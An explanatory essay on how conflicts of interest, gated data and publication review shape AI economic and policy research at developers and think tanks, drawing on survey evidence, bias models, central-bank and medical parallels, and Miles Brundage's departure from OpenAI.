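# Policy and Economic Research Inside AI Developers and at Independent Think Tanks

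## What policy and economic research on AI is, and who pays for it

Policy and economic research on AI covers how AI systems affect jobs, wages and growth, how many people and firms use them, and what rules governments should set for the companies that build them. Some researchers work for developers, the companies that build and sell the most capable ("frontier") models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They study the effects of their own employer's products. This is an obvious reason to doubt their findings, because the company with the most to lose from a finding also pays the researchers, often holds the data, and may have to approve publication.

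### What the research produces

Some economists study whether AI is already changing who has work. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP covering between 3.5 and 5 million US employees a month. They ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could plausibly do. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed fifths of occupations fell about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026, while in the other three fifths it grew about 10%. Employment in the exposed group was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three fifths. They found no such gap for experienced workers and no economy-wide job loss. They call the 19% a description, not a causal estimate, partly because it shrinks when they control for education.

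Some research measures who uses AI and for what. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share of US businesses using AI at 17% to 20% between December 2025 and May 2026. Other surveys give very different figures. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares the Census figure for firms with a survey of individuals, about 41% of whom reported using generative AI for work. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that 69% of firms use AI, based on a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries. Much of the difference probably comes from who answers and what the question covers. In November 2025 the Census Bureau widened its question from the use of AI in producing goods or services to its use in any business function. A chart by Willison (2026), in *The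 U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, shows the rates restarting at a higher level and includes a warning against comparing the two series.

Developers measure use with their own usage data, which are records of what people ask a product to do. Companies usually publish these data only as totals. The Anthropic Economic Index, for example, reports what share of queries to Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, relates to each of many work tasks.

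Proposals for regulation set out what lawmakers should do. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), which had seventeen authors, called for AI rules to be based on scientific evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), a critique, identifies five of the seventeen, including Meta's vice president of AI research, as having company affiliations that the proposal did not disclose.

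Some of this research is forecasting. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI specialists, forecasters with unusually accurate records, and the general public how AI would affect the US economy. The median respondent in every group expected growth of 2.5% a year, somewhat above official baselines. If AI progressed rapidly, the experts expected the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, and they attributed about half of that drop, or some 10 million jobs, to AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, the 69 economists put the chance that this rapid scenario would best describe 2030 at 14%. Developers also publish forecasts, such as Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, in which knowledge workers' wages and job prospects suffer only in scenarios where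 the economy grows faster than it ever has.

The intended readers are mostly officials, legislators and managers. *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026) quotes Molly Kinder, a former Brookings Institution researcher, as saying that lawmakers are reluctant to act without more data on jobs. Journalists pass the findings on to the public. When Google reported in July 2026 that AI was helping workers and not replacing them, major news outlets repeated the conclusion in their headlines. Economists also read one another's work. The Technology Policy Institute's *BLS Data, School Phone Bans, and AI's Effects on Labor Markets* (2026) describes a May 2026 workshop where economists from OpenAI, Anthropic, LinkedIn and Zillow presented findings from their firms' data to an academic audience.

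### Four kinds of employer and funder

In-house research is done by a developer's own employees. According to Anthropic's *Economics* page, the team's purpose is to publish and fund work that helps policymakers and the public prepare for AI. OpenAI's economists describe themselves in OpenAI's *The “How” and “Why”* as a small team within an AI lab and start from the belief that AI is transformational. According to Tiku, the company gets expertise that keeps some of an outsider's authority, and the economist gets coveted data, computing power, better pay and perhaps stock. Some of the work is for the company itself. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, described part of it as weighing the public costs of the company's decisions against its commercial interests, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI* (2026).

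Universities pay professors a salary but mostly leave them to find their own research funding. Yotzov and colleagues, several of whom work at universities and several at central banks, thank a British research council, a private foundation and a Stanford programme for funding. University researchers may still have ties to industry. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* reports that the large majority of computer science faculty have at some point taken Big Tech money or held a Big Tech job.

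Governments employ researchers partly to answer their own questions. Furman (2026), in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, compares the White House Council of Economic Advisers, which Furman once ran, to an in-house think tank for the president. (A think tank is an organisation that produces research meant to inform policy.) Britain set up the AI Economics Institute in June 2026. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026) states that the institute will not set policy, that "live policy questions" will shape its agenda, and that it will publish "selected analysis". A government, too, can therefore choose not to publish unwelcome research. In a joint statement in the same document, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft commit to working closely with the institute and sharing what they learn about AI use.

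The remaining employers are nonprofit institutes, funded by foundations, rich individuals and companies, sometimes including developers. One is the Forecasting Research Institute, whose co-authors on the economic forecasts came from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and three universities. The categories of employer overlap. OpenAI brings university economists onto its research team part-time as "Economists in Residence", so a professor at Northwestern can also be on a developer's staff.

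### Five questions about independence

Readers can learn little about a study from the author's employer alone, so it helps to ask who paid for the study, who chose the question, who controls the data, who could have stopped publication, and where the author hopes to work next.

A conflict of interest is a financial, professional or ideological stake that an author has in the result, and money is the most familiar kind. The American Economic Association (AEA), which publishes several leading economics journals, requires authors to name every interested party that has given them $10,000 or more in the past three years. Its *Disclosure Policy* counts access to data as support in kind, and its definition of an interested party includes those with political or ideological stakes. For example, a foundation with a pro-market ideology is an interested party when the paper is about taxes. The concern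 has a basis outside AI. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* that research funded by drug and device makers routinely reports higher effectiveness.

A funder can influence research a great deal by choosing the question, without changing any results. Coca-Cola paid for extensive research on the link between sedentary living and obesity. That link may be real, but studying it still draws attention away from sugar. In AI, the influence can be subtler. Pamela Mishkin, who led OpenAI's economic research team for a time, told Tiku that companies sometimes focus on a future in which every worker's job is automated, rather than on more mundane harms such as worse working conditions.

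Control of data matters because much of it is gated, meaning that researchers can use it only with the holder's permission, and they may have no way to check it. Meta supplied data to academics through a programme called Social Science One, and several papers based on it had come out before anyone discovered that the dataset was missing nearly half of the users with identified political preferences. Bak-Coleman and colleagues, who recount this, see no sign that Meta did it on purpose.

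Papers by company staff usually go through publication review, in which managers or lawyers may change, delay or refuse them. For outside researchers, a contract may give a funder or data provider a right to review, which lets it see results early and sometimes veto publication. The AEA's *Disclosure Examples* require authors to declare even a review meant only to protect confidential information. Both kinds of review create a risk of selective release, where a company publishes favourable results and holds back the others. Bak-Coleman and colleagues list papers from Meta finding that Facebook helps people grieve, live longer and vote. They allow that each finding may well be true, but a reader who saw only those papers would still get the wrong idea of Facebook.

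An author's hope of a future job is the hardest interest to detect. Stephen Casper, now a professor at Harvard's Kennedy School, told Tiku from a former office at MIT that most people on the floor had some idea of a future working for Anthropic. This is one person's impression, and nobody has counted. The AEA's rules cover past support and present positions, so they would not reveal a graduate student's plan to apply for a job next spring.

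A study can have independent funding and still depend on an AI developer for its data. Suppose an economist at a public university wants to know whether call centres hire fewer people after they buy an AI agent. A national science agency funds the project, and she chose the question before she spoke to any company, so she looks independent in both respects. But she needs records of how call centres use the agent, which only the developer has. The developer agrees to share them but leaves out the fields that show when a client cancelled a human contract. Her study now depends on the developer for its data, and a little for its question too, because she can no longer ask about cancellations.

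The contract gives the developer thirty days to check her draft for confidential material, but no power to block publication. However, she also wants next year's data, and she knows the developer decides whether she gets it. Her co-author, a doctoral student, has applied to work there. They could truthfully write in the acknowledgements that they received no payment from any AI company, and most readers would take that to mean the study was independent. The AEA's rules would require her to disclose the data access and the thirty-day review, but not her co-author's application.

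Her result may still be right. If she finds that hiring fell sharply, the arrangement makes the finding more believable, because it goes against the developer's interests. If she finds no effect, readers should learn about the missing fields before accepting the result.

### Research and advocacy

Research starts with a question whose answer could embarrass the funder, and the researchers intend to publish whatever they find. Advocates start with a position and collect facts that support it. Readers need to know which of the two they are reading. Advocacy can be scrupulously accurate, and academics do plenty of it. For example, Bak-Coleman and colleagues, most of them at universities, spend the last part of their article urging journals and governments to adopt new rules.

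Inside a company, economic research and policy advocacy are different jobs. In March 2026, Anthropic announced both the Anthropic Institute, a research group that includes its economists, and an expansion of its Public Policy team. The institute is to report "candidly about what we're learning", while Public Policy works on matters where the company "has defined priorities and perspectives", including export controls and infrastructure investment. Someone on the policy team who told a Senate committee that the evidence on export controls favoured the other side would be doing the job badly, as would an economist who withheld a finding because a senator might quote it.

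The two jobs remain different when they share a boss, but the research job gets harder. OpenAI's economists report to its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, according to a summary of WIRED's reporting in Particle News' *OpenAI faces scrutiny over economic research as departures highlight publishing limits*. An executive in that position has to consider both what lawmakers will believe next month and what the economists may publish. The reporting line by itself is weak evidence of interference, since a good executive might shield the researchers, but an outsider cannot tell from a published paper which consideration took priority.

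### What insiders see and what outsiders can publish

Researchers inside AI developers see data that outsiders lack, but they have less freedom to publish. For *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) followed individual Anthropic employees over time as they took up new AI tools. They report that by August 2026 interactive AI agents were logging six hours for every hour an employee worked, while junior posts made up a shrinking share of technical hiring. No professor could have written that paper without the company's help. Brad Carson, who chairs a political action committee backed by Anthropic, told Tiku that he had received policy papers from former academics whose new tech employers had refused to let them publish. Carson would not name the firms, so the claim is hard to check. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher, gave greater freedom as one reason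 for leaving OpenAI in 2024.

How much outside researchers lose without AI developers' usage data depends on the question. Mishkin doubts that usage data can predict layoffs at all, because a worker's chats with ChatGPT will not reveal that the employer is about to redesign the whole workflow, while someone watching the employer might see it coming. Researchers found the 19% gap among young workers in payroll records, which come from neither AI developers nor think tanks. But to find out whether the losses fell where AI replaces human tasks or where it assists with them, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the Anthropic Economic Index, which sorts Claude queries this way and was available because Anthropic had chosen to release it.

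## How a financial stake changes findings and readers' trust

A financial stake can change what researchers find and how much readers believe them. Readers may doubt a sound study because of who paid for it, or believe a slanted one because they don't know who paid for it. Most of the evidence on both effects comes from medicine, central banks and surveys of economists rather than from AI.

### An experiment on readers

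In *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas* (2025), Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues showed people a research finding, then told them something about its author or data and asked whether they still believed it. In autumn 2023, they surveyed 469 leading economists from two research networks and an expert panel, 777 other academic economists, and 1,280 American adults from a representative sample, not counting people who failed an attention check.

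Each person read nine short vignettes in random order, seven about economics and two about science. One described a finding that a ride-sharing company brings a city more benefits than costs. Respondents rated their belief in each finding on a five-point scale from "not at all" to "completely". They then read a disclosure; in the ride-sharing case, some learned that the data came from the city government and others that the company had supplied them. Finally, they rated how the disclosure changed their trust on a seven-point scale. Because the disclosures were assigned at random, differences between the groups' answers can be attributed to the disclosure rather than to the paper's quality.

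The team converted the answers into percentages, counting "somewhat undermines my trust" as a 20% fall and "seriously undermines" as 50%. On that scale, a conflict of interest lowered trust in the economics papers by 28% on average. The choice of percentages is a judgement call. When the team asked OpenAI's GPT-4 Omni to put numbers on the same phrases, it gave 50% and 75%, which would have made the average fall much larger. The ranking of the conflicts is therefore more reliable than any single percentage.

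| What respondents learned | All | Public | Other economists | Leading economists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company supplied the data and kept the right to review the paper | −52% | −46% | −58% | −55% |
| Author of a paper on executive pay was seeking a seat on a company board | −42% | −45% | −42% | −36% |
| Author took a consulting fee from an interested firm | −40% | −45% | −39% | −29% |
| Author took a research grant from an interested firm | −34% | −38% | −33% | −28% |
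| Company supplied private data; result favoured its industry | −27% | −32% | −23% | −20% |
| Company supplied private data; result went against its industry | −13% | −21% | −5% | −6% |
| Author had already written a book on the same side | −12% | −19% | −6% | −5% |
| Company supplied the data and waived the right to review | +12% | +3% | +23% | +19% |

The company's right to review reduced trust more than any payment did. However, the vignette described a strong version of this right, in which the company could also control which findings became public. A right to check a draft only for confidential material, which the experiment did not test, might reduce trust much less. Waiving the right raised trust by 12%, almost entirely among economists, who presumably know what such a clause can do. This is a reason to read the exact terms of agreements such as OpenAI's with outside economists.

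Trust also fell by 42% if the author was seeking a board seat, and by 30% if the offer came two years after publication. Barrios and colleagues argue that the hope of a job distorts research most where there are few possible employers, because a researcher who displeases one cannot easily turn to another. Few companies build frontier AI models, so this argument would apply to researchers who hope to work for one.

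Economists were more forgiving of conflicts of interest in their own field. When an author had taken $1 million in fees from a trading firm, trust fell by 15% among financial economists and by 36% among economists who study competition between firms. For a paper on supermarket mergers by a paid expert witness, trust fell by 23% among competition economists and by 39% among financial economists. The team interprets this as reluctance to admit bias in close colleagues. Alternatively, specialists may rely less on information about the author because they can judge a paper in their own field on its merits.

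### Why the size of the payment matters so little

A consulting fee of $10,000 lowered trust by 37%, and a fee of $1 million lowered it by 44%. Barrios and colleagues think this small difference fits motivated reasoning better than the idea that sponsors simply buy results. If readers believed that sponsors buy results, they should expect a fee a hundred times larger to buy much more bias. An economist who likes a sponsor and wants to work with it again may check unwelcome results more often than welcome ones, perhaps without noticing, and a small fee could be enough to start the habit.

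This evidence concerns what readers believe, and only indirectly how researchers behave. Each respondent also saw just one sum, with no other amount for comparison, which alone would shrink the difference in their reactions to small and large sums. The amount still mattered to readers. Among leading economists, a $10,000 grant reduced trust by 21% and a $1 million grant by 32%. In the supermarket vignette, mentioning that a private client had paid the author $400,000 increased the loss of trust from 20% to 36%. Still, a professor who takes a small fee from an AI developer can't expect readers to treat it as trivial.

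### What bias does to the value of a finding

To get from lost trust to lost value, Barrios and colleagues use a model from Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*. As Pauker (2005), in *The Clinical Interpretation of Research*, pointed out, it is simpler to write in odds. After a positive result, the odds that a claim is true are:

odds = R × [(1 − β) + uβ] / [α + u(1 − α)]

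- R is the odds that the claim was true before anyone did the study.
- β is the chance that an unbiased study misses a real effect, so 1 − β is its power, the chance of detecting one.
- α is the false-positive rate, the chance that an unbiased study reports an effect where there is none.
- u is the bias: the share of would-be null results that the researchers report as positive.

If half of 2,000 claims are true, R is 1. With power of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.05, unbiased researchers correctly confirm 800 of the true claims and wrongly confirm 50 of the false ones, so a positive finding is true with probability 800/850, or 0.94. If they instead report 30% of their would-be null results as positive, they add 60 of the 200 true claims they would have missed and 285 of the 950 false claims they would have rejected. There are now 860 true positives and 335 false ones, and the probability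 falls to 860/1,195, or 0.72.

An unbiased positive result multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 16, while a biased one multiplies them by only about 2.6. It would take roughly three biased studies to provide as much evidence as one unbiased study, even if their biases were unrelated.

The model cannot be used to estimate u, the amount of bias, which is the quantity in dispute. Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, called Ioannidis's argument partly circular, since its assumptions sharply limit how much any study can prove. Ioannidis (2007) replied that the equations work with or without bias. Both points can be true, because the equations only show the effect of whatever amount of bias is assumed.

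Barrios and colleagues measure a paper's value by how far it raises a reader's belief in its claim. The conflict-of-interest discount is the loss in that value compared with an identical paper without the conflict. In the example it is 1 − 0.72/0.94, or about 24%. Their survey didn't measure the discount directly, because respondents may have suspected a conflict before reading about one, and so trusted the paper a little less from the start. The team corrects for this with a second formula:

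discount = r / [1 − λ(1 − r)]

Here r is the fall in trust after the disclosure, and λ is the share of papers that readers expect to have conflicts. To estimate λ, the team checked 551 articles published in the *American Economic Review* between 2019 and 2023 and found a potential conflict in 39% of them, most often from gated data. With r at 0.28 and λ at 0.39, the discount is 39%, so a conflicted paper is worth 61% of one without a conflict.

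Given the example's prior odds and error rates, a reader who applied a 39% discount would have to believe that conflicted authors turn about two thirds of their null results into positive ones.

The discount also depends on λ, the share of papers that readers expect to have a conflict. If readers expected no conflicts, the discount would equal the 28% fall in trust. If they expected the 29% share that the team found in another journal, it would be 35%. For papers where the data provider kept a right to review, the team reports a discount of 58%, using a λ of 23%. But the team found an explicit right to review in only 4.5% of articles, and using that share would give a discount of 53%.

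In a published reply, Stucke and Bentley accept the logic of a discount but question how anyone can know the share of conflicted work. They also think a discount misses bias that spreads through authors who have no conflict themselves. Later researchers build on an early biased paper, cite one another, and eventually stop citing the original. Their example is the "consumer welfare" standard in US competition law, which the Supreme Court took from a 1978 book by Robert Bork. More than 400 later court decisions cited the standard, but only 16 cases cited the book. A developer's data could spread in much the same way, through papers whose authors took no money from the developer.

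### How honest papers can add up to a misleading record

*Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* explains that hypotheses in Ioannidis's model are either true or false. But policymakers usually want to know how large an effect is, and simple arithmetic shows how far releasing results selectively can distort the estimate.

Suppose a developer runs 200 studies of how its product affects users' wages, and the true effect is zero. Each study has a standard error of 2 percentage points, so about two thirds of the estimates fall within 2 points of the truth. About 100 estimates come out above zero, and the developer publishes only those. The positive half of a bell curve centred on zero averages about 0.8 standard errors, so the published estimates average 0.8 × 2, or 1.6 points. A reviewer who pooled the 100 papers in the usual way would report a gain of 1.6 points,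 give or take 0.4. Adding more papers selected the same way would shrink the margin of error but not the bias.

Even if the product actually cut wages by 2 points, about one study in six would still show a gain, and those gains would average about 1 point.

Developers' enormous datasets can shrink this error by making studies more precise, but they still leave the analyst many choices. In a 2025 keynote address, Ioannidis described testing whether vitamin E levels predict death in a large US health survey. An analyst could adjust for or leave out each of 20 other factors, which makes about a million possible analyses. Some 700,000 suggested that vitamin E lowered the risk of death, and 300,000 suggested that it raised it. An analyst could therefore pick the answer they preferred and still describe the method truthfully.

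### Central banks and government grants

Central banks offer a useful test of whether people with a stake actually reach different findings. Under quantitative easing (QE), a central bank buys large amounts of bonds to stimulate the economy. Many of the economists who study whether QE works are employees of the banks that carry it out, a position much like that of in-house economists at AI developers.

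*Fifty shades of QE* (Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 54 studies of quantitative easing by 116 authors. Every paper with a central bank author found a statistically significant effect on output, compared with half of the papers by academics alone. On average, the studies estimated that bond purchases worth 1% of GDP raised output by 0.24% at the peak. Estimates in papers written entirely by central bankers were about 0.15 percentage points higher than those in papers by academics, after adjusting for the country and for the number and experience of the authors.

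Fabo and colleagues found that central bank economists who reported larger effects of quantitative easing (QE) on output went on to better careers. An estimate one standard deviation higher was associated with a rise of about half a rank, such as halfway from economist to senior economist. They also surveyed 24 central banks and found that management always reviewed papers before release at 38% of them. The most suggestive evidence comes from Germany's Bundesbank, whose leaders opposed QE and whose researchers found smaller effects on output than academics did. This evidence is statistically weak, but it fits the idea that researchers lean towards their bosses' views. Fabo and colleagues acknowledge a more innocent explanation, that people who believe in policy may choose to work at institutions that make it.

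In *Fifty Shades of QE Revisited*, Weale and Wieladek (2023) reanalysed the data and found that a few very large estimates, all from papers with many central bank authors, accounted for much of the gap. When they used methods that give such outliers less weight, the difference in peak output effect fell from 0.16 points to 0.06 or less and was no longer statistically significant. The findings on careers and on the tone of abstracts held up. Weale and Wieladek wrote some of the papers in the sample, one of them while both worked at the Bank of England, so they have a stake of their own. In their reply, Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues (2023) saw no reason to give the outliers less weight, because most were influential papers in respectable journals.

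Both sides may be right. The typical central bank paper seems to be only slightly more optimistic than the typical academic one, but a few are much more optimistic, and those few influence policy debates. The dispute over outliers does not affect the gap in statistical significance, because significance is a yes-or-no measure and has no extreme values.

Barrios and colleagues used this case to check whether readers' distrust is about right. They put the QE results into the bias model, which implied that a rational reader should lose 16% of her trust on learning that the authors work for a central bank. In their survey, trust fell by a similar 14.5% for the nearest equivalent, an expert witness for the US Department of Justice. However, they set the bias u at 0.5, the gap between 100% of papers with significant results and 50%. In the model, u is the share of would-be null results that turn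 positive, which is 1 if every central bank paper reports an effect. The rational fall in trust would then be 26%, so readers would be too trusting.

The evidence that government funding changes findings is weaker than its reputation suggests. A fiscal multiplier measures how much economic output changes for each extra euro of public spending or tax cuts, so a large multiplier is an argument for spending. *Biases in fiscal multiplier estimates* (Asatryan, Havlik and colleagues, 2020) examined 1,069 estimates from 104 studies. Studies with a project grant from any source found multipliers 0.28 higher, compared with an average multiplier of 0.85. That matches the 33% difference that Barrios and colleagues, citing this paper, attribute to government funding. Grants directly from governments or ministries made no statistically significant difference. Grants from national science agencies were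 associated with multipliers 0.54 higher, and grants from foundations and research institutes with multipliers 0.36 lower.

Asatryan and colleagues find only weak support for a funding bias. It is hard to see why science agencies, which usually rely on academic reviewers, would influence results more than ministries with budgets to defend. Economists' politics and national background were more clearly associated with their results. Economists who favoured free markets reported multipliers 0.10 to 0.21 lower than those who favoured a larger role for government, though not every version of that comparison was statistically significant. The national pattern was weaker in teams with members from different countries, perhaps because co-authors challenged one another.

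### What medicine shows about study design

Medical researchers have studied industry funding for far longer. Barrios and colleagues pooled 53 articles that compare industry-backed medical research with other medical research. Overall, the odds of a result favourable to the sponsor were 1.39 times as high in studies with conflicts of interest as in other studies. At that odds ratio, if half of independent studies favoured a drug, about 58% of studies with conflicts would.

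The differences between types of study were much larger. The ratio was 1.26 for randomised trials, 2.09 for studies of whether a drug is worth its cost, and 22.4 for observational studies, in which researchers analyse what happened without controlling who got the treatment.

The gap between trials and observational studies is probably real, but those figures exaggerate it. Most of the individual ratios for trials lie between 2 and 5. The pooled figure is so low mainly because one article, with a ratio of 1.07, has a very narrow margin of error and so gets a very large weight. That article covers only 26 trials, far too few for such precision, so its figure probably measures something else. In a larger set of psychiatric drug trials, 44% of industry-funded results favoured the drug, compared with 23% of the others.

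The "observational" group includes reviews and clinical guidelines, which leave authors even more room for opinion. In one comparison of review articles on passive smoking, 29 of the 31 by authors with conflicts of interest had conclusions that suited the tobacco industry, compared with 10 of the other 75.

Drug trials leave less room for bias than observational studies because researchers make the main decisions before they see any results. They assign the drug at random and usually have to register in advance which outcome they will measure. In an observational study, researchers must choose the comparison group, the period and the adjustments, often after seeing the data. Most research on AI and employment is observational, since nobody can randomly assign AI to half of a country's employers.

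A sponsor can still influence a trial by choosing the question. Ioannidis found that, in large trials designed to show that a drug is not much worse than a rival, the sponsor's drug succeeded 96.5% of the time. These trials may be very well done, but sponsors choose the comparison and decide how much worse counts as "not much worse".

### Whether the results apply to AI

Surveys measure what people say about their trust, which may differ from how they act. Respondents knew this survey was about conflicts of interest. Only 18% of the leading economists and 8% of the others took part, and they may have been the ones who cared most about the subject. Somewhat reassuringly, the team found no sign that the order of the questions mattered, and economists reacted to the two science vignettes much as the public did.

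Evidence from readers' behaviour is more mixed. Conflicted papers in the two economics journals received about as many citations as the rest. In medicine, a study that Barrios and colleagues cite found that disclosing industry ties made a paper 7% to 16.5% less likely to appear on a list of recommended research for family doctors. So some readers may discount conflicted papers less in practice than they say they do. They may also doubt the disclosures, since 78% of economists said their own had been adequate but only 2% said the same of economists in general.

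Another objection is that conflicted authors may know more, as in-house economists with their employer's data often do. The discount compares a conflicted paper with an otherwise identical one without a conflict. Often no such paper exists, and a conflicted paper with 61% of the value is more useful than no paper. Barrios and colleagues do not try to measure the benefits of conflicted research, and do not call for a ban on industry ties.

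It is also unclear how well these numbers apply to other fields. Ioannidis warned against assuming that biases found in one field also exist in another. When asked about technology companies, he said their goals may or may not serve humanity and placed them between drug makers and tobacco companies. He added that the question was outside his expertise.

A drug company wants its drug to work, so readers know which results to doubt, but an AI developer's interests are less clear. Evidence that AI can replace many workers may help the developer sell to employers and impress investors, but it may also lead to regulation. Before discounting a finding about jobs, a reader must therefore decide which result the company would have preferred.

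Central banks are a closer parallel for in-house research than drug trials are, because their economists work for the institution they assess and often need its approval to publish. For outside researchers who depend on company data, Uber provides an example from the technology industry. After finishing a commissioned study for Uber, an academic asked for data for an independent, unpaid one. According to leaked messages quoted by Barrios and colleagues, some executives feared that Uber would "lose editorial control". A senior colleague saw little risk, because Uber could work with him on how to frame the study and "we also decide what data we share with him".

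## Miles Brundage's departure from OpenAI

Miles Brundage worked on OpenAI's policy teams for six years. In October 2024, two days before his last day, he published *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, which explains why he wanted to do policy work elsewhere. He describes from the inside pressures that the studies of central banks could only infer from published results. The account is friendly, and he may have left out harsher criticism. He thanks Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, for comments on earlier versions.

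### His work at OpenAI

Brundage joined OpenAI's Policy team in 2018 as a research scientist. He later headed the company's policy research, and his last post was Senior Advisor for AGI Readiness. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Brundage used "AGI readiness" more broadly to mean the ability to develop, deploy and govern increasingly capable systems safely and to people's benefit. He distinguished OpenAI's readiness from the world's, which includes governments' ability to regulate OpenAI, so his job included thinking about how to constrain his employer.

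Some of his teams' work changed how OpenAI released its models. The teams started its external red teaming programme, in which outside experts try to make a model misbehave, and led work on its first several system cards, which describe a model's tests and risks. They also published research on the effects of language models and AI agents on society, on the regulation of frontier AI, and on compute governance, the use of control over AI chips as a policy tool. In his last post Brundage advised the executives and the board, so presumably much of that work never became public.

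### Why he left

Brundage gave several reasons for leaving and said it was hard to rank them. One was that publishing had become too difficult. He wrote that OpenAI was now so prominent, and people reviewed its output from so many angles, that he struggled to publish on every topic that mattered to him. He also lacked time for some of them.

In his post, Brundage names no paper that OpenAI blocked and no finding that it changed. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, reported that the company had placed "increasingly restrictive limits" on what Brundage could say, a stronger claim than the post makes. Brundage describes something closer to friction than to censorship. Friction can still bias which research gets published, because a researcher with six topics and time for two may choose the two that will pass review fastest.

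Brundage thought some limits on publishing were reasonable for a company, and he had helped write several versions of OpenAI's policy. His complaint is more believable because he knew what the rules were for and was partly criticising his own work. Meyer also recalls that Altman had rebuked Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, for co-authoring a paper that implicitly criticised the company. Toner was a director, not an employee, but researchers who heard about the rebuke could have concluded that they too risked one if they published criticism of OpenAI.

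Brundage also wanted to be less biased. He wrote that it is hard to be impartial about an organisation while working closely with its people every day, and that he was sure some bias had affected his analysis despite his efforts. Disclosure rules do little about this, because an author can declare fees and shares but hardly a wish to avoid embarrassing a colleague. An Anthropic employee who owns shares in the company made a similar point in the comments on the philosopher Carlsmith's post *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). The employee thought that social surroundings, a secure high-status job and the appeal of having inside knowledge distorted judgement far more than the shares did. Another commenter replied that people are not aware of everything that influences them, which is a fair objection to anyone's ranking of their own biases.

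People would have been suspicious of even unbiased work from industry, and Brundage thought they were right to question its policy ideas, given the money at stake. He believed that AI was improving very quickly and that policymakers needed to act more urgently, but found that such claims "are often dismissed as hype when they come from industry".

Being disbelieved and being unable to publish are different problems that need different remedies. If OpenAI had dropped all review of his papers, Brundage could have published everything, but readers would still have wondered whether his salary influenced his work. Readers would trust an academic's paper more readily, but a strict data contract may keep it from them. Such restrictions probably harm readers more than distrust does, because readers can discount a paper they distrust but cannot correct for one they never see. Restrictions also make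 readers more sceptical when they know about them, as Barrios and colleagues found with a company's right to review.

Employees at some developers now speak very freely. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI companies were racing towards disaster, and two colleagues who stayed publicly supported parts of his account. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, the company's alignment science lead, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. Hubinger added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than any human. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned. These were personal opinions on social media, though, and they reveal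 little about whether an economist at Anthropic could publish an unwelcome result from the company's data.

Brundage also left because he had done much of what he set out to do. He had already told the executives and the board a fair amount about what OpenAI needed to do and where the gaps were, and he thought he could do more for the world's readiness from outside. He judged that neither OpenAI, nor any other frontier developer, nor the world was ready for AGI. He added that OpenAI's leaders would probably agree, and that being unready now was different from being off track.

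Meyer suggests another explanation. OpenAI had hired senior policy staff with political experience, including Chris Lehane, and Brundage's job had narrowed from safety testing and current AI policy to preparing for AGI. Shortly before he left, he also lost the economic research group. Early employees at fast-growing companies often lose influence to senior hires in this way, and Meyer thinks this may have finally prompted Brundage to leave. The explanation is speculative, and Brundage had not responded to Meyer's request for comment. It is compatible with the reasons Brundage gave, because a smaller job is easier to leave.

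Brundage acknowledged that by leaving he would lose access to some information about the most advanced systems. He thought that public information was enough to justify urgency, and that the gap between what developers had and what they sold was small. But his own post contains a counterexample that an outsider would have learned about late. People inside the companies had understood for some time that a model performs better if it uses more computing power while answering, whereas public analysis of what this meant for policy had only recently begun. Brundage also told readers that, in many or most cases, people who could work at OpenAI should do so.

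### The end of the AGI Readiness team

OpenAI disbanded the AGI Readiness team when Brundage left. Its economists, who had worked under Pamela Mishkin, moved under Ronnie Chatterji, the new chief economist and a former adviser in the Obama and Biden White Houses. The economists later had their own dispute over publishing. The rest of the staff went to other teams. Brundage arranged to hand some projects to Josh Achiam, who was building a team called Mission Alignment.

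Rosie Campbell, who had worked closely with Brundage, left in late 2024. Campbell had joined in 2021 to help set up safety policies for the service through which other companies use OpenAI's models, and later worked on tests for dangerous capabilities, the governance of AI agents and the possibility of sentient AI. In a farewell message, Campbell praised OpenAI for supporting neglected and slightly odd policy research, but could no longer see a place to do it there after Brundage left and the team disbanded.

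Campbell's message does not mention any ban on the research. But a company can end a line of work without banning it, by spreading the people who do it across teams with other priorities. A generous publication policy would not prevent this, because there would be no paper to review. Companies reorganise for many ordinary reasons, so this case alone does not show that OpenAI wanted the work to stop.

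### An institute for auditing AI companies

In 2025, Brundage co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit think tank that launched on 15 January 2026. It wants independent auditors to check developers' claims about safety and security, much as accountants check a company's books. AVERI plans some pilot audits with companies but does not intend to become an auditing firm. At launch, it had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it sought to cover 14 staff and two years of operations, according to *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026).

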